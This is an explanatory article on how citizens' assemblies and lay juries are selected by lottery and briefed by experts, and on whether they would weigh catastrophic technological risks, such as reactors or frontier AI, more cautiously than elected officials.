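# Citizens' assemblies for high-stakes technology decisions, and how lay juries weigh catastrophic risk

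## What citizens' assemblies are, and what it would mean for one to be more cautious

A citizens' assembly is a group of ordinary people, picked by lottery so that together they resemble the population, who hear evidence on a public question, discuss it and write recommendations. Governments have mostly used such groups for matters like climate policy, town planning and health care. Some researchers now want to ask them whether a technology that might cause a disaster should go ahead at all. In April 2026 Luke Kemp, a Cambridge researcher who studies the collapse of societies, suggested that citizen juries with expert briefings should have a say in existential decisions that now rest with private companies, according to Stanford University's *Why democracy may be our best defense against collapse* (2026). Landemore, Sorota and Tang (2023), in *Why picking citizens at random could be the best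 way to govern*, had already called for a global assembly, commissioned by the United Nations, to agree on the boundaries of AI. More detailed proposals for an assembly on frontier AI have appeared in 2026.

Many who favour the idea expect that ordinary people, once informed, will take more care over a possible catastrophe than the officials they elect.

### From invitation to report

A mini-public is any group selected by lottery to resemble a population that meets to learn about and discuss a public question. Choosing people for a public role by lottery is called sortition. Usually a government starts the process. It sets the exact question, called the remit, and normally says in advance how it will respond to the answer. According to Participedia's *Citizens' Jury* (2010), an entry in an online catalogue of participation methods, the government should then leave running the panel mostly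 or entirely to an independent organiser.

The organiser sends out invitations. In Australia organisers typically take a sample of addresses from a postal database; others dial telephone numbers at random or hire a market research company. The people who accept form the pool. A second lottery then selects the panel from the pool, within quotas, which are lower and upper limits on how many members may come from a given group, such as an age band. Organisers often pay members for their time, because many people could not otherwise take part.

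Members receive an information pack and spend the first meeting hearing an overview and getting comfortable with one another. Then they hear witnesses. Some give neutral technical background, while others speak for a particular viewpoint and must give reasons for it. Members question the witnesses, often after preparing questions in small groups, and professional facilitators work to keep the discussion fair. Members then weigh the evidence, narrow the list of possible recommendations and decide on the rest by consensus or vote. Many panels require a supermajority, generally 70% or more, and some also publish a minority report. Members usually draft the report themselves. In the process outlined by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, the public authority then responds to each recommendation and gives its reasons.

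An assembly's report is nearly always advisory. Some authorities have promised in advance to carry out whatever a jury recommended, but juries usually have no legal power to bind anyone. A panel that decided whether a reactor or an AI system went ahead would depart from normal practice.

### The main formats and where they came from

Ancient Athens filled many public posts by lot. Bagg, in *Sortition as Anti-Corruption*, draws on work by Oliver Dowlen to argue that the Athenians did this mainly to stop anyone from packing the offices with followers, and less to make officeholders representative of the people. He argues that late medieval Italian republics used lotteries for similar reasons. Modern organisers use lotteries to make assemblies both representative and independent, but the argument about dangerous technologies relies more on independence.

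The modern formats date from the 1970s and 1980s, and their names overlap. Pielke, in *Can democratic deliberation help the practice of democracy?*, prefers "citizens assembly" for all of them, because "jury" suggests a verdict that is right or wrong. A citizens' jury usually means a mini-public of perhaps 12 to 50 people that hears witnesses over a few days and answers a set question. Ned Crosby developed it in the United States and ran his first in 1974, on health care. Peter Dienel introduced a similar model in Germany in the same decade. Participedia gives 12 to 25 members as the usual size but also lists Australian juries of 43, 54 and 100 and a German one of 500. A citizens' assembly in the strict sense is larger and slower, often with 50 to 200 people who meet over several weekends and write recommendations.

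The deliberative poll, which the political scientist James Fishkin devised in 1988, differs in that it measures members' opinions before and after discussion and does not require them to agree on anything. Researchers survey a random sample, then invite its members to a weekend of small-group discussion, with briefing papers and sessions in which competing experts and politicians answer their questions. At the end, the researchers ask the original survey questions again. Stanford University's *What is Deliberative Polling®?* reports that more than 150 have been held so far, in over 50 countries and jurisdictions. The OECD's *Innovative Citizen Participation and New Democratic Institutions*, which describes twelve models, likewise distinguishes making recommendations from gauging citizens' opinion.

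Consensus conferences were designed to consider technology. The Danish Board of Technology, which assessed innovations for the Danish government, ran more than 20 of them between 1987 and 2011, according to Participedia. Each had a lay panel, drawn by lot, that met for a few days. Lay members have more control over the evidence than jurors usually do, because they help frame the questions and choose the experts who answer them. Britain held its first consensus conference in 1994, on plant biotechnology. Its 16 lay members included a retired engineer, an airline pilot and a road sweeper, according to the Open University's *Consensus conferences*.

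Use of all these formats has grown quickly since the mid-2000s. The OECD counted 716 cases in 28 of its member countries between 1979 and 2023, with more than 80,000 randomly selected participants and a peak of 62 new cases in 2021. Growth has continued since then. The *2025 review* (2026) of a report by the University of Wuppertal and the association Mehr Demokratie lists 58 mini-publics launched or completed in Germany in 2025, and over 400 there to date. The German total is more than half the OECD's total for 28 countries, so the two counts probably use different criteria. Of the 148 cases that the OECD added for 2021 to 2023, 60 dealt with the environment. The OECD explains this by saying that elected politicians find it hard to trade off short-term losses against long-term gains.

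### Catastrophic and existential risk

A catastrophic risk is the risk of an event that kills or harms people on a very large scale. An existential risk is the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future prospects. The second part of that definition comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who in 2002 included any outcome that would "permanently and drastically curtail" the potential of intelligent life from Earth. Toby Ord later wrote similarly of threats to humanity's long-term potential.

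Researchers disagree about what counts as lost potential. Cremer and Kemp (2021), in *Democratising Risk*, point out that Bostrom measures potential by technological maturity, meaning the highest feasible level of productivity and control over nature. By that measure, a future in which people live sustainably and equitably for a billion years without major technical progress is an existential catastrophe, as extinction in a nuclear war would be. Cremer and Kemp doubt that many people would agree. Whoever drafts a jury's remit chooses the definition its members use, and this affects how they weigh a risky technology. If they learn to count permanent stagnation among the worst outcomes, and not only extinction, they have a reason to approve it.

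### The argument for using juries

The case for juries begins with the claim that elections make officials focus on the short term. John and MacAskill, in *Longtermist Institutional Reform*, put the usual time horizon of elected politicians at two to five years. Politicians want to win the next election, so they favour policies with quick, visible benefits and defer the costs. They also depend on firms, either for financial support or because the firms are important to the economy, and firms with short horizons press them to adopt the same ones. Guerrero (2024) argues in *Lottocracy* that elections lead politicians to play down long-term catastrophic concerns. For example, a safeguard against an accident that will probably not happen this decade costs money now and wins few votes.

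John and MacAskill think that citizens' assemblies can remove almost all of the short-term pull of elections, party interests and campaign finance, because jurors have no seat to defend or campaign to fund. Bagg agrees that people chosen by lot escape the career incentives of officials, but points out that newcomers to a hard subject depend on the facilitators and experts who frame it. If a panel held real power, interest groups would go to great lengths to capture its staff. They could also bribe the members. Boston Review's *Lottocracy* notes that a company can promise a well-paid job to a randomly selected legislator, just as it can to an elected one. Bagg's remedy is to give juries a narrow task. A jury that judges between rival claimants by a well-defined standard needs little training and offers few openings for manipulation. Deciding whether to license a particular reactor is much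 closer to such a task than setting energy policy, although nobody has a well-defined standard for how much danger is acceptable.

Jurors also share the ordinary human causes of short-sightedness. John and MacAskill's list includes impatience, over-optimism about controlling risks, and responding more to vivid dangers than to abstract trends. They propose a permanent "futures assembly" of 50 to 250 well-paid members who would serve for about two years, with an explicit mandate to represent future generations. They expect this mandate to make members look much further ahead than ordinary citizens do. A one-off citizens' jury normally has no such mandate.

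The argument also requires that informed lay people can judge the matter. Cremer and Kemp rely here on theoretical work and computer models by Lu Hong and Scott Page, in which a diverse group of problem-solvers was more accurate than a less diverse one, even though its members were individually less accurate. Those models deal with problems that have a right answer, such as how likely a reactor's containment is to fail. They don't cover value judgments, such as how small a chance of mass death is worth accepting for cheaper electricity. Experts have no special authority on such judgments, which may be the better reason for asking citizens. Bagg thinks that most people can handle complex political questions in a well-designed setting, but has doubts about open-ended lawmaking, which would take years to learn. In Roberts and Escobar's research on citizens' juries in Scotland, as summarised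 by Participedia, 93% of participants said afterwards that citizens are able to make decisions on complex issues, though this figure does not measure whether their decisions were good.

Supporters conclude that juries will guard against disaster better than officials do. This follows only if the pressures on officials push them towards danger, as they often may. But a minister who would be blamed for an accident, and get no credit for years without one, has an electoral reason to refuse a new technology that a juror lacks. Removing elections may also remove useful opposition. Greene (2026), in *Lottocracy*, a review of Guerrero's book of the same title, argues, following John Stuart Mill, that a deliberating body needs organised opponents, including some who simply obstruct, to protect it against groupthink. Guerrero's design would replace elected legislatures with 20 single-issue legislatures,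 each with 450 randomly chosen members, and has no obvious place for such opponents.

### More cautious than whom, and about what

One group is more cautious than another when it accepts less risk from a particular hazard, whether by refusing a technology, delaying it or adding safeguards. A claim that an assembly is more cautious must therefore specify both the hazard and the comparison group. Researchers can compare jurors' views with the views they held earlier, with those of members of the public who have not deliberated, or with those of elected officials.

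Most of the available figures compare jurors' views before and after deliberation, because such surveys are easy to run. In a deliberative poll in South Korea in August 2011, the share of participants who thought the country should possess nuclear weapons fell from 53% to 34%. The participants became more cautious about a nuclear-armed South Korea, but to show that they had become more cautious than the public, the organisers would need a control group of comparable people who answered the same survey at the same time without the briefing and discussion. To compare participants with officials, the officials would have to face the same question with the same evidence. Even then, the two would not be fully comparable, because the officials' vote would have consequences, whereas a panel's advice usually has none until somebody acts on it.

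Whether an assembly is more cautious can depend on what it is compared with. In an invented case, a region wants to replace a coal-fired power station with a nuclear reactor, and a panel of 100 residents considers the plan. Before hearing the evidence, 60 of them would approve it; after a week of evidence, 45 would. A survey that week finds 35% of the public in favour, and the regional parliament has already approved the plan with 55% of its votes. On the danger of a reactor accident, the panel is now more cautious than it was and more cautious than parliament, but less cautious than the public.

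Suppose the region follows the panel's majority and refuses the reactor, and the coal station runs for ten more years because nothing else can replace it. Its smoke kills 30 people a year, or 300 in all. Over the same ten years, the reactor would have had a 1 in 10,000 chance of an accident that killed 5,000 people, which averages out at half a death. The refusal is cautious about accidents but reckless about smoke, so calling it "the cautious choice" is unclear without saying which hazard is meant. It is still not plainly irrational, since it rules out the single worst event, and people can reasonably disagree about how much extra weight a disaster deserves over the same number of deaths spread across a decade.

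In real decisions, too, a protective measure can create a danger of its own, which Cremer and Kemp call a response risk. They mention the proposal to cool the planet by spraying reflective particles into the stratosphere. If a war or another calamity stopped the spraying for a long period, the suppressed warming would return quickly. They also warn that governments can use the fear of extinction to justify emergency powers that outlast the emergency. In South Korea, a supporter of nuclear weapons could object that the participants who changed their minds had accepted a greater risk of attack from the North.

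Cremer and Kemp nevertheless hold that citizens often show "a significant risk aversion in comparison to their government". They cite surveys in which the public shows little support for using nuclear weapons and strong support for action on climate change. But the respondents had not deliberated, and Cremer and Kemp themselves call such surveys notoriously difficult to interpret. They also cite climate assemblies that recommended sweeping policy changes. Members of these assemblies had deliberated, but some assemblies were given the goal in advance. A British assembly, for instance, considered how to reach net zero emissions by 2050, so strong measures were the natural answer. No known study has put the same existential-risk decision to a random jury and to elected officials. The evidence on whether juries would take more care over human survival is therefore indirect, and comes from lesser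 hazards or from comparisons with people other than the officials who would otherwise decide.

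## How the members are chosen by lot

In the simplest lottery, an organiser would draw 100 names from the whole population and all 100 people would come. Everyone would have the same chance of serving, and every group would on average get seats in proportion to its size, including groups the organiser had never thought of counting. Real lotteries fall short of this because most people say no. Flanigan, Gupta and colleagues (2020), in *Neutralizing Self-Selection Bias in Sampling for Sortition*, learned from organisers that typically only 2 to 5% of the people contacted are willing to take part. Those people also differ from the rest, and a simple draw among them would produce a lopsided panel, so organisers add a second lottery with quotas.

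### From 7,000 addresses to 40 members

In November 2025 EPFL, the Swiss federal institute of technology in Lausanne, held a citizens' assembly on AI for French-speaking Switzerland. EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) gives the recruitment figures. The Federal Statistical Office supplied 7,000 randomly selected addresses of people aged 16 or over, balanced by age and sex. Each person received a letter asking them to fill in an online questionnaire about AI and say whether they could attend for four days. Of those invited, 734 answered the questionnaire, 177 volunteered and 40 served. The volunteers made up 2.5% of those invited, near the bottom of the usual range.

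To choose the 40, the organisers sorted the volunteers by age, sex, education and political self-placement and set a target for each category. They then gave each volunteer a selection probability that would bring the panel as close as possible to all the targets at once. When someone refused or could not come, they drew a replacement from the other volunteers in the same way.

| Share of each group | Respondents (734) | Volunteers (177) | Members (40) |
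|---|---|---|---|
| University-level education | 44.0% | 49.2% | 37.5% |
| Living in the canton of Vaud | 17.3% | 26.6% | 22.5% |
| Politically left (0–3 on a 10-point scale) | 25.8% | 27.3% | 29.7% |
| Politically right (8–10) | 11.2% | 6.8% | 8.1% |

Compared with everyone who answered the questionnaire, volunteers were more often graduates, less often on the right, and more often from Vaud, the canton where the assembly met. The weighted draw more than offset the difference in education. Of the roughly 87 volunteers with a degree, 15 served (about 17%), compared with 25 of the other 90 (28%). These comparisons leave out the nine in ten invited people who did not answer the questionnaire. The organisers suspect that the technical subject put off people who felt they knew too little about it.

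Switzerland's organisers could get addresses from a single national office. Germany's municipalities hold its population registers, so organisers there must first choose which towns to draw from. They do this in 42 draws, one for each combination of federal state and town size, according to *City Sampling for Citizens' Assemblies* (2025). Britain and the United States have no population register. French organisers dial telephone numbers at random, so they have to decide whether to accept each volunteer before they know who else will volunteer.

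### Why quotas and equal chances conflict

Suppose 8 graduates and 2 non-graduates volunteer for a panel of 4. Half the population are graduates, so the quotas require 2 of each. Both non-graduates must then serve, so their selection probability is 1. The 8 graduates share the other 2 seats, so each has a probability of 2/8, or 0.25. A lottery that treated all ten alike would give each a probability of 0.4, but only 28 of the 210 possible panels include both non-graduates, so it would meet the quotas only about 13% of the time.

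Looser quotas allow more equal chances of selection. If the organisers accepted a panel with only one non-graduate, they could give each non-graduate a probability of 0.5 and each graduate 0.375. But non-graduates would then hold a quarter of the seats even though they are half the population.

The unequal chances are also less unfair than they look, because quotas can cancel out differences in willingness to join. Suppose the organisers had invited 200 graduates and 200 non-graduates, and 4% of the graduates and 1% of the non-graduates had joined the pool. Graduates in the pool then had a 25% chance of selection, while non-graduates were certain of a seat. Before anyone replied, an invited graduate therefore had a 1% chance of a seat (4% × 25%), and so did an invited non-graduate (1% × 100%).

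Flanigan and colleagues turned this into a general method in 2020. The method gives each volunteer a weight of 1/*q*, where *q* is the person's probability of joining the pool when invited, and scales the weights so that the selection probabilities add up to the number of seats. Organisers only have data on people who said yes, so the researchers estimated *q* by comparing the pool with survey data on the general population. They proved that, under certain assumptions, everyone in the population approaches an equal chance of reaching the panel as the number of invitations grows. Most later methods instead try to equalise chances among the volunteers, which does not require estimating *q*.

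### How leximin draws a panel

Real panels have quotas on several traits, such as age, sex, region and education, and finding even one panel that meets them all can be a hard computing problem. Older software picked members one at a time, choosing at random among the volunteers who seemed unlikely to make a quota impossible to meet later. This greedy method usually found a valid panel, but it didn't control each volunteer's chance of being chosen.

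Flanigan, Gölz and colleagues (2021), in *Fair algorithms for selecting citizens’ assemblies*, replaced it with an algorithm called leximin, which works out the fairest possible lottery first and draws the panel afterwards:

1. The software finds a few valid panels, meaning groups of volunteers of the right size that meet every quota.
2. It works out how to divide the probability among these panels so that the volunteer with the lowest chance of serving has as high a chance as possible.
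3. It looks for another valid panel that would improve the result most, typically one that includes the volunteers who are worst off, and adds it to the list.
4. It repeats the second and third steps until no further panel would help. The lowest chance is then as high as the quotas allow. Among the lotteries that achieve this, it picks the one with the highest second-lowest chance, and so on upwards.
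5. It draws one panel from the list, using the probabilities it has calculated.

There are usually far too many valid panels to list, but a theorem guarantees that some fairest lottery uses only a few of them. For the ten volunteers, four panels are enough. Each contains both non-graduates and a different pair of graduates, and each is drawn with probability 0.25, so every graduate has the required 0.25 chance of being chosen.

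The researchers compared leximin with LEGACY, the greedy program that Britain's Sortition Foundation had used to recruit panels. They ran both on the volunteer lists and quotas of ten real panels from Europe and North America. In nine of the ten, LEGACY gave some volunteers almost no chance of selection. The largest pool had 1,727 volunteers for 110 seats, an average chance of 6.4%. LEGACY gave the least favoured person at most a 0.03% chance, while leximin gave everyone at least 2.6%. Across the ten panels, the lowest chance under leximin was between 26% and 65% of the average. In the median case, 46% of the pool had a lower chance under LEGACY than leximin gave to anyone.

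LEGACY gave the lowest chances of selection to people with several traits that were each too common in the pool. These people are probably keener to volunteer, but Flanigan and colleagues calculated that this could not make up for their low chance of selection. The least favoured volunteers typically had less than a hundredth of the average chance. To make up for that, they would have had to join the pool more than a hundred times as often as other people, which is impossible when the average person joins 2 to 5% of the time.

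By June 2021 the Sortition Foundation had used leximin for more than 40 panels.

### Transparency, false answers and dropouts

The public cannot easily tell whether a lottery run inside a computer is fair. For an assembly in Michigan, Flanigan and colleagues helped the organisers turn leximin's result into a list of 1,000 panels, numbered 000 to 999, and lottery machines then picked one by drawing three digits live. Volunteers could check their own chance of being chosen by looking up how many of the panels they were on. Flanigan, Kehne and Procaccia (2021), in *Fair Sortition Made Transparent*, studied how to make such lists while keeping the chances close to those leximin had calculated.

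Volunteers report their own traits, and some may lie. Suppose one of the eight graduates claims to have no degree. The pool then appears to have seven graduates and three non-graduates, so the liar's chance of selection rises from 0.25 to 0.67, while each real non-graduate's falls from 1 to 0.67. The panel still meets its quotas on paper, but two times in three, one of its supposed non-graduates is a graduate. A company that wanted a friendly member on a panel about its reactor would have a reason to encourage such a lie.

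Leximin is particularly easy to exploit, according to Baharav and Flanigan (2024), in *Fair, Manipulation-Robust, and Transparent Sortition*. It raises the lowest chances without regard to how high the others go, so someone who guesses which combination of traits is scarce can push their own chance all the way to 1. An alternative called minimax keeps the highest chance as low as possible. It resists lying well, but often leaves many volunteers with no chance at all. Baharav and Flanigan's own algorithm, Goldilocks, limits both extremes by minimising this sum:

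(highest chance ÷ average chance) + (average chance ÷ lowest chance)

They tested it on data from nine real panels. On seven, its lowest and highest chances of selection were each within 10% of the best any method could achieve by optimizing that one alone. On the panel where it did worst, its lowest chance was 70% of the best possible and its highest was 1.38 times the best possible, compared with 3.5 times for leximin.

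A well-chosen panel can lose its balance before it meets. Months may pass between the draw and the first session, and some members drop out or fail to appear. Assos, Baharav and colleagues (2025) collected records from 3 assemblies in the United States and 22 in Canada for *Alternates, Assemble! Selecting Optimal Alternates for Citizens' Assemblies*. Young people, Indigenous people, racial minorities, people in less permanent housing and those with the least education dropped out at higher rates. The researchers suggest that illness, a failed childcare arrangement or a last-minute shift change is harder for people with little money to overcome. Dropout therefore tends to remove the people quotas are often meant to bring in.

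Organisers keep alternates on standby, but they must choose them before they know who will leave. Some draw a complete second panel under the same quotas. Assos and colleagues instead used data from past assemblies to estimate each member's chance of dropping out, simulated 300 sets of dropouts, and chose the alternates who would best restore the quotas on average. If the estimates were exactly right, a group of alternates half the size of the panel would do as well as having the whole pool available. When they tested the method on the actual dropouts from three American assemblies, it generally did better than the methods based on practice, but its estimates of who would leave were accurate for only one of the three.

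Gambhir, Flanigan and Roth (2025) addressed this weakness in *Near-Optimal Dropout-Robust Sortition*. Their algorithm chooses an original panel that can withstand the worst pattern of dropouts within a margin of error around the estimates, including cases where many people leave for the same reason. It also keeps every volunteer's chance of selection within limits set by the organiser. In tests on real data, preparing for far worse dropouts than occurred tended to reduce representativeness more than preparing too little did. Tighter limits on the chances of selection also made the panel less representative after dropouts.

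### Drawing as randomly as possible

Leximin fixes each volunteer's chance of serving, but not who serves with whom. In the four-panel lottery for the ten volunteers, the first graduate always serves with the second and never with the third. This depends only on which panels the software happened to find, and the quotas don't require it.

de Azevedo and Gölz (2026), in *Maximally Random Sortition*, propose giving every valid panel the same probability. For the ten volunteers this means a draw from all 28 valid panels. Each graduate is on 7 of them and so still has a chance of 0.25, but can now serve with any of the others. An organiser can explain the method in one sentence: draw the right number of names, check the quotas, and start again until a draw meets them all. With ten volunteers this would take about eight attempts on average. With hundreds of volunteers and dozens of quotas it would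 take far too long, so the researchers wrote a program that reaches the same result faster. It counts the ways to complete a partly filled panel, then goes through the pool and includes each person with a probability equal to the share of completions that contain them. When there are too many quotas to count at once, it counts with some of them and checks the rest by repeated draws.

The program found a panel in 78 of 86 real lotteries within 20 minutes. The eight lotteries where it failed all had quotas on at least eight traits. The table gives average results for the lotteries that all four methods could handle. "Variety" is a scaled measure of how many different combinations of traits a typical panel contains.

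| Method | Lowest chance | Highest chance | Inequality of chances (Gini, 0 = equal) | Variety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LEGACY (greedy) | 2.1% | 87.6% | 0.505 | 0.908 |
| Leximin | 8.0% | 97.5% | 0.441 | 0.823 |
| Goldilocks | 7.7% | 95.8% | 0.443 | 0.830 |
| All valid panels equally likely | 3.4% | 90.9% | 0.478 | 0.914 |

Maximum randomness thus makes panels more varied but chances of selection less equal. A second version keeps leximin's chances and makes the draw as random as possible within them, which avoids most of this trade-off. Its variety score was 0.910, but it takes much more computing and worked for only 48 of the 86 lotteries.

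De Azevedo and Gölz also ran each method with one set of quotas removed, such as those for age, and checked how often the panel would have met those quotas by chance. Leximin and Goldilocks often could not meet them, because none of the few panels on their lists had the right mix. The maximally random methods did better. This test is more relevant to panels on dangerous technology, because organisers rarely set quotas on attitude to risk and so depend on chance for a typical mix of bold and cautious members. A method that draws from more panels gives them a better chance of getting that mix.

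However, transparency becomes harder. The organisers can publish a random sample of valid panels and draw one live, but the sample has to be large. With 1,000 volunteers and 10,000 listed panels, a volunteer's published chance of selection could still differ from the true one by up to 2.5 percentage points, which is a lot for someone whose true chance is 4%.

### What a larger panel buys

Suppose for now that everyone invited accepts, so that the panel is a true random sample. If a share *p* of the population holds some view, the share on a panel of *n* people will fall within about 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*) of *p* 95% of the time. A view that 5% of people hold will be missing from the panel with probability 0.95ⁿ. The last column of the table gives the probability that, if 60% of the public oppose a project, most of the panel's members will support it when they arrive.

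| Members | 95% margin for a view held by half the public | Chance that a view held by 5% is missing | Chance of a majority opposed to the public's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 28 points | 54% | 16% |
| 40 | 15 points | 13% | 7% |
| 100 | 10 points | 0.6% | 2% |

A panel of 12 is also evenly split 18% of the time in this case, so a third of such panels would start without the public's majority. Any comparison between a small jury's verdict and the views of the public or officials has to allow for this. If a jury of 12 is more cautious than a parliament, the lottery may just have picked cautious people by chance. Halving the margin of error takes four times as many members, which soon becomes expensive and makes it harder for everyone to speak.

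Quotas reduce sampling error for the traits they cover and for views closely tied to those traits. If men and women differed sharply on nuclear power, a quota on sex would also make the panel's balance of opinion on it vary less from one draw to another. Quotas hardly change the error for views that have little to do with age, sex or schooling.

The size of a country has almost no effect on how large its panel needs to be. *Can a Few Decide for Many?* (Caragiannis, Micha and Peters, 2024) treats people and policy options as points in a space, where the distance between a person and an option measures how much that person dislikes it. The paper compares the total distance for the option a random panel would choose with the total for the population's best option. The panel size needed to come close to the best depends on the accuracy required and, weakly, on the number of options. It does not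 depend on the size of the population, so by this reasoning a panel for the United States need be no larger than one for Luxembourg.

This result is an average over many possible draws, but one panel may make a decision about a catastrophic risk only once. Caragiannis and colleagues point out that a simple lottery can produce the worst possible panel, even if it rarely does. They found that another algorithm, Fair Greedy Capture, limits how bad even the unluckiest draw can be. Their model also assumes that everyone selected takes part.

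A permanent assembly could instead represent small groups over time. *Temporal Panel Selection in Ongoing Citizens' Assemblies* (2026) examines how to give groups too small for a seat on every panel their share of seats across a series of panels, while larger groups still get their share on each one. This would suit a body that oversees a technology for years, but it would not help a group with no seat on the panel that approved a particular reactor.

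### What quotas cannot repair

A larger panel reduces the effect of chance but doesn't correct for differences between people who accept an invitation and people who decline. Suppose half the population is wary of new technology, at every age and level of education, and wary people are twice as likely to accept. Two-thirds of the volunteers will then be wary. A panel of 100 drawn from them can match the population in its numbers of women, pensioners and graduates and still have about 67 wary members instead of 50. Sending more invitations would produce a larger pool with the same bias. A lottery also cannot remove errors that nearly everybody shares.

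Measured differences of this kind can be large. In 2022 the government of Luxembourg set up a climate assembly with 60 members and 40 substitutes. Paulis, Pilet and colleagues (2024), in *Fair Enough?*, compared its members with the population, using official statistics for education and nationality and surveys for political attitudes:

| | Members | Population |
|---|---|---|
| Luxembourg citizenship only | 53% | 53% |
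| Master's degree | 40% | 30% |
| No more than upper secondary education | 36% | 46% |
| Find politics very interesting | 43% | 24% |
| Satisfied with the government | 80% | 60% |

The assembly matched the population exactly on nationality, but differed by about 20 points on interest in politics and on satisfaction with the government, which is more than chance would normally produce in a group of 60. On the assembly's own subject, 77% of members thought that protecting the environment mattered more than jobs and economic opportunities, while 51% of the public put the economy first. The attitude surveys date from the start of the process, so most of the difference probably comes from who agreed to take part, and little from what they learned there.

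These biases could make a panel more cautious or less. Members who care more about the environment than the public does will probably accept less climate risk. Members who are unusually satisfied with the government may be readier to believe its regulators that a reactor is safe. Neither trait measures attitude to risk, and the Luxembourg figures cannot show whether volunteers are more or less cautious than the wider public.

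The obvious remedy is to set quotas on attitudes as well, but Paulis and colleagues report that organisers rarely do so. Political opinion is a partial exception. Assos and colleagues list some measure of it among the usual quotas, and give the example of a 100-member panel for Wisconsin with 40 to 44 Democrats, 40 to 44 Republicans and 12 to 20 undecided voters. EPFL's organisers used political self-placement. People on the right made up 11.2% of the survey's respondents but 6.8% of the volunteers. The draw raised their share to 8.1% of the panel, which left them about one member short of their share in the survey.

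Quotas on attitudes create their own problems. Organisers can use a census to set a quota for women, but they need a survey to set one for people who distrust nuclear regulators, and the people who refuse invitations may also refuse surveys. Each extra quota also reduces the number of possible panels that meet all the quotas, and tends to make volunteers' chances of selection less equal. Volunteers can also misstate an opinion with less risk of being caught than if they misstate their age, because nobody can check an opinion.

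EPFL's organisers already had some of the data for such a quota, because they had asked all 734 questionnaire respondents how worried they were about AI. Of these, 63% were very or extremely concerned that it might become too powerful or uncontrollable. EPFL AI Center reports how the volunteers differed from the other respondents in canton, education and politics, but not whether they were more or less worried about AI.

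## How the members are briefed by experts

Most members of a citizens' assembly arrive knowing little about its subject, and other people decide much of what they learn there. In *Experts and evidence in deliberation*, Roberts, Lightbody and colleagues (2020) cite research which found that information influences participants' opinions more than anything else in the process. They studied three citizens' juries on wind farms, held in Scottish towns in 2013 and 2014 with 47 members in all, and compared them with nine other panels on energy and the environment. They warn that poor handling of witnesses and evidence leaves a panel highly open to manipulation.

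### The remit and the oversight group

The body that commissions a panel usually has the most say over its remit, and the wording can favour one answer. In September 2022 Wellcome Connecting Science, a British organisation that promotes public discussion of genetics, asked a jury whether there were "any circumstances" in which the government "should consider" changing the law to allow the editing of human embryos for serious genetic conditions. According to Curato, Parry and van Dijk's *UK Citizens’ Jury on Human Embryo Editing Evaluation Report*, some jurors asked whether this wording favoured a yes. Their concern was reasonable because someone who would forbid almost every use could still answer yes, since one exception is enough and considering a change does not commit the government to making it. The organisers had planned a yes-or-no vote, but switched to a scale from 0 to 10 because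 a simple vote might polarise the group. The 21 jurors were patients and relatives who had answered an open call, so their answers do not represent the public's, but a panel chosen by lot can face the same kind of question.

A remit can also leave out options. For example, a panel allowed only to recommend where to bury nuclear waste cannot recommend that the country stop producing it.

The main safeguard is an oversight group that reviews the remit, the briefing material and the list of witnesses for bias. Whoever appoints the group could fill it with allies, so Roberts and colleagues want it to include people with a range of positions on the issue. One useful test is whether both supporters and opponents in the group think the remit leaves room for their answer. It also helps to tell jurors who sits on the group and why the remit is worded as it is. The organisers of the embryo jury did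 not do this at first, so the jurors had to ask.

### The briefing book

Organisers often write the briefing book themselves, and the oversight group checks it. In Scotland, the organisers compiled a handbook from published sources. Jurors took it home only after the first of their two Saturdays, when they had already heard and questioned the witnesses.

A committee can catch false statements fairly easily, but a misleading selection of true ones is harder to spot. A booklet about a proposed reactor could describe the Chernobyl accident at length and give deaths from coal smoke a single line, or do the reverse, without any errors. If each side writes its own section, with equal space, neither can leave out or play down the other's best evidence, but this doesn't add views that nobody on the committee holds.

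Organisers have less control over what witnesses say in the room. The Scottish organisers asked for slides in advance and received none, and some witnesses then made claims they could not support. Three of the seven witnesses later said that the organisers should have screened the evidence. Roberts and colleagues lean towards making the evidence public instead, because vetting slides could undermine the witnesses' independence. If organisers stream the hearings or publish recordings, outside experts can point out mistakes. Members need those corrections before they vote, so the timetable has to leave time between the evidence and the vote.

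### Who chooses the witnesses

Roberts and colleagues rank five ways of choosing witnesses, from least to most preferable:

1. The commissioning body recommends them.
2. The oversight group recommends them.
3. The members decide how the organisers should find and select them.
4. The members choose from a menu of people who have agreed to appear.
5. The members name the people they want.

A 2007 climate summit in London, held to inform the British environment department's policy, shows why the commissioning body speaks last. The government's speaker had 20 minutes, while speakers from business, trade unions, a consumer body and academia had five, and nobody presented an opposing argument.

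When members choose the witnesses, those new to the subject do not know whom to ask and may pick people who already agree with them. On several Australian panels, organisers or the oversight group therefore chose the first day's speakers, and members chose later ones. Members of the South Australian juries on nuclear waste, for example, picked their speakers from long lists of candidates. The Dutch climate assembly of 2025 went further and let members decide, as far as possible, which experts to invite.

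In practice, organisers often take whichever experts agree to come. The Scottish organisers approached 25 people to find seven witnesses, and had to use a member of their own oversight board as one of them. A project on electricity in New Brunswick, Canada, approached 34 to find seven. Neither project paid its witnesses, and people with strong views are more willing to give up a Saturday unpaid. Volunteering therefore skews the witnesses much as it skews the pool of members, but there is no second lottery to correct it. All seven Scottish witnesses were men. The Loop's *Citizen assemblies must report on expert diversity and inclusion* argues that assemblies should publish how diverse their experts are, which would at least make such gaps visible.

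Money can also skew the evidence. One Scottish witness thought it unfair to put industry representatives, who can prepare slick presentations, beside people from voluntary groups. The gap would probably be wider for a technology that a few rich companies control. Organisers could pay for preparation and coaching for the poorer groups, since equal speaking time does not close the gap.

Each Scottish jury also heard a witness who was meant to be neutral. Jurors found him helpful but doubted his neutrality, and he appeared without an opponent to challenge him. Roberts and colleagues recommend having several witnesses answer questions together as a panel, which would let the others correct a supposedly neutral speaker.

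### Questioning them

The Scottish witnesses spoke for 10 to 15 minutes each, and each session ended with about 20 minutes of questions. The witnesses answered the remaining questions by email before the second Saturday. Four of them doubted that jurors could learn much in the time, and each of the four thought his own evidence was sound and his opponents' evidence was poor. Yet several said the questioning was tougher than they had expected, and the researchers saw jurors concentrate on facts and on why the witnesses disagreed.

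No witnesses attended the second Saturday. Two organisers acted as "information officers", who used the handbook and the testimony to answer questions and sometimes challenged the jurors when they agreed too easily. This helped the jurors, but it also gave two people considerable influence just as the jurors were making up their minds. As a safeguard, the officers were limited to material that everyone had already seen.

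At the embryo jury, experts spoke for seven or eight minutes without slides and then went from table to table. Jurors could not call new witnesses, but they could send questions to absent experts and get answers the next day. The speaker who argued for waiting appeared only in a recording from Australia, so jurors could not question her at their tables as they could most of the others. A live video link would have come closer to equal treatment.

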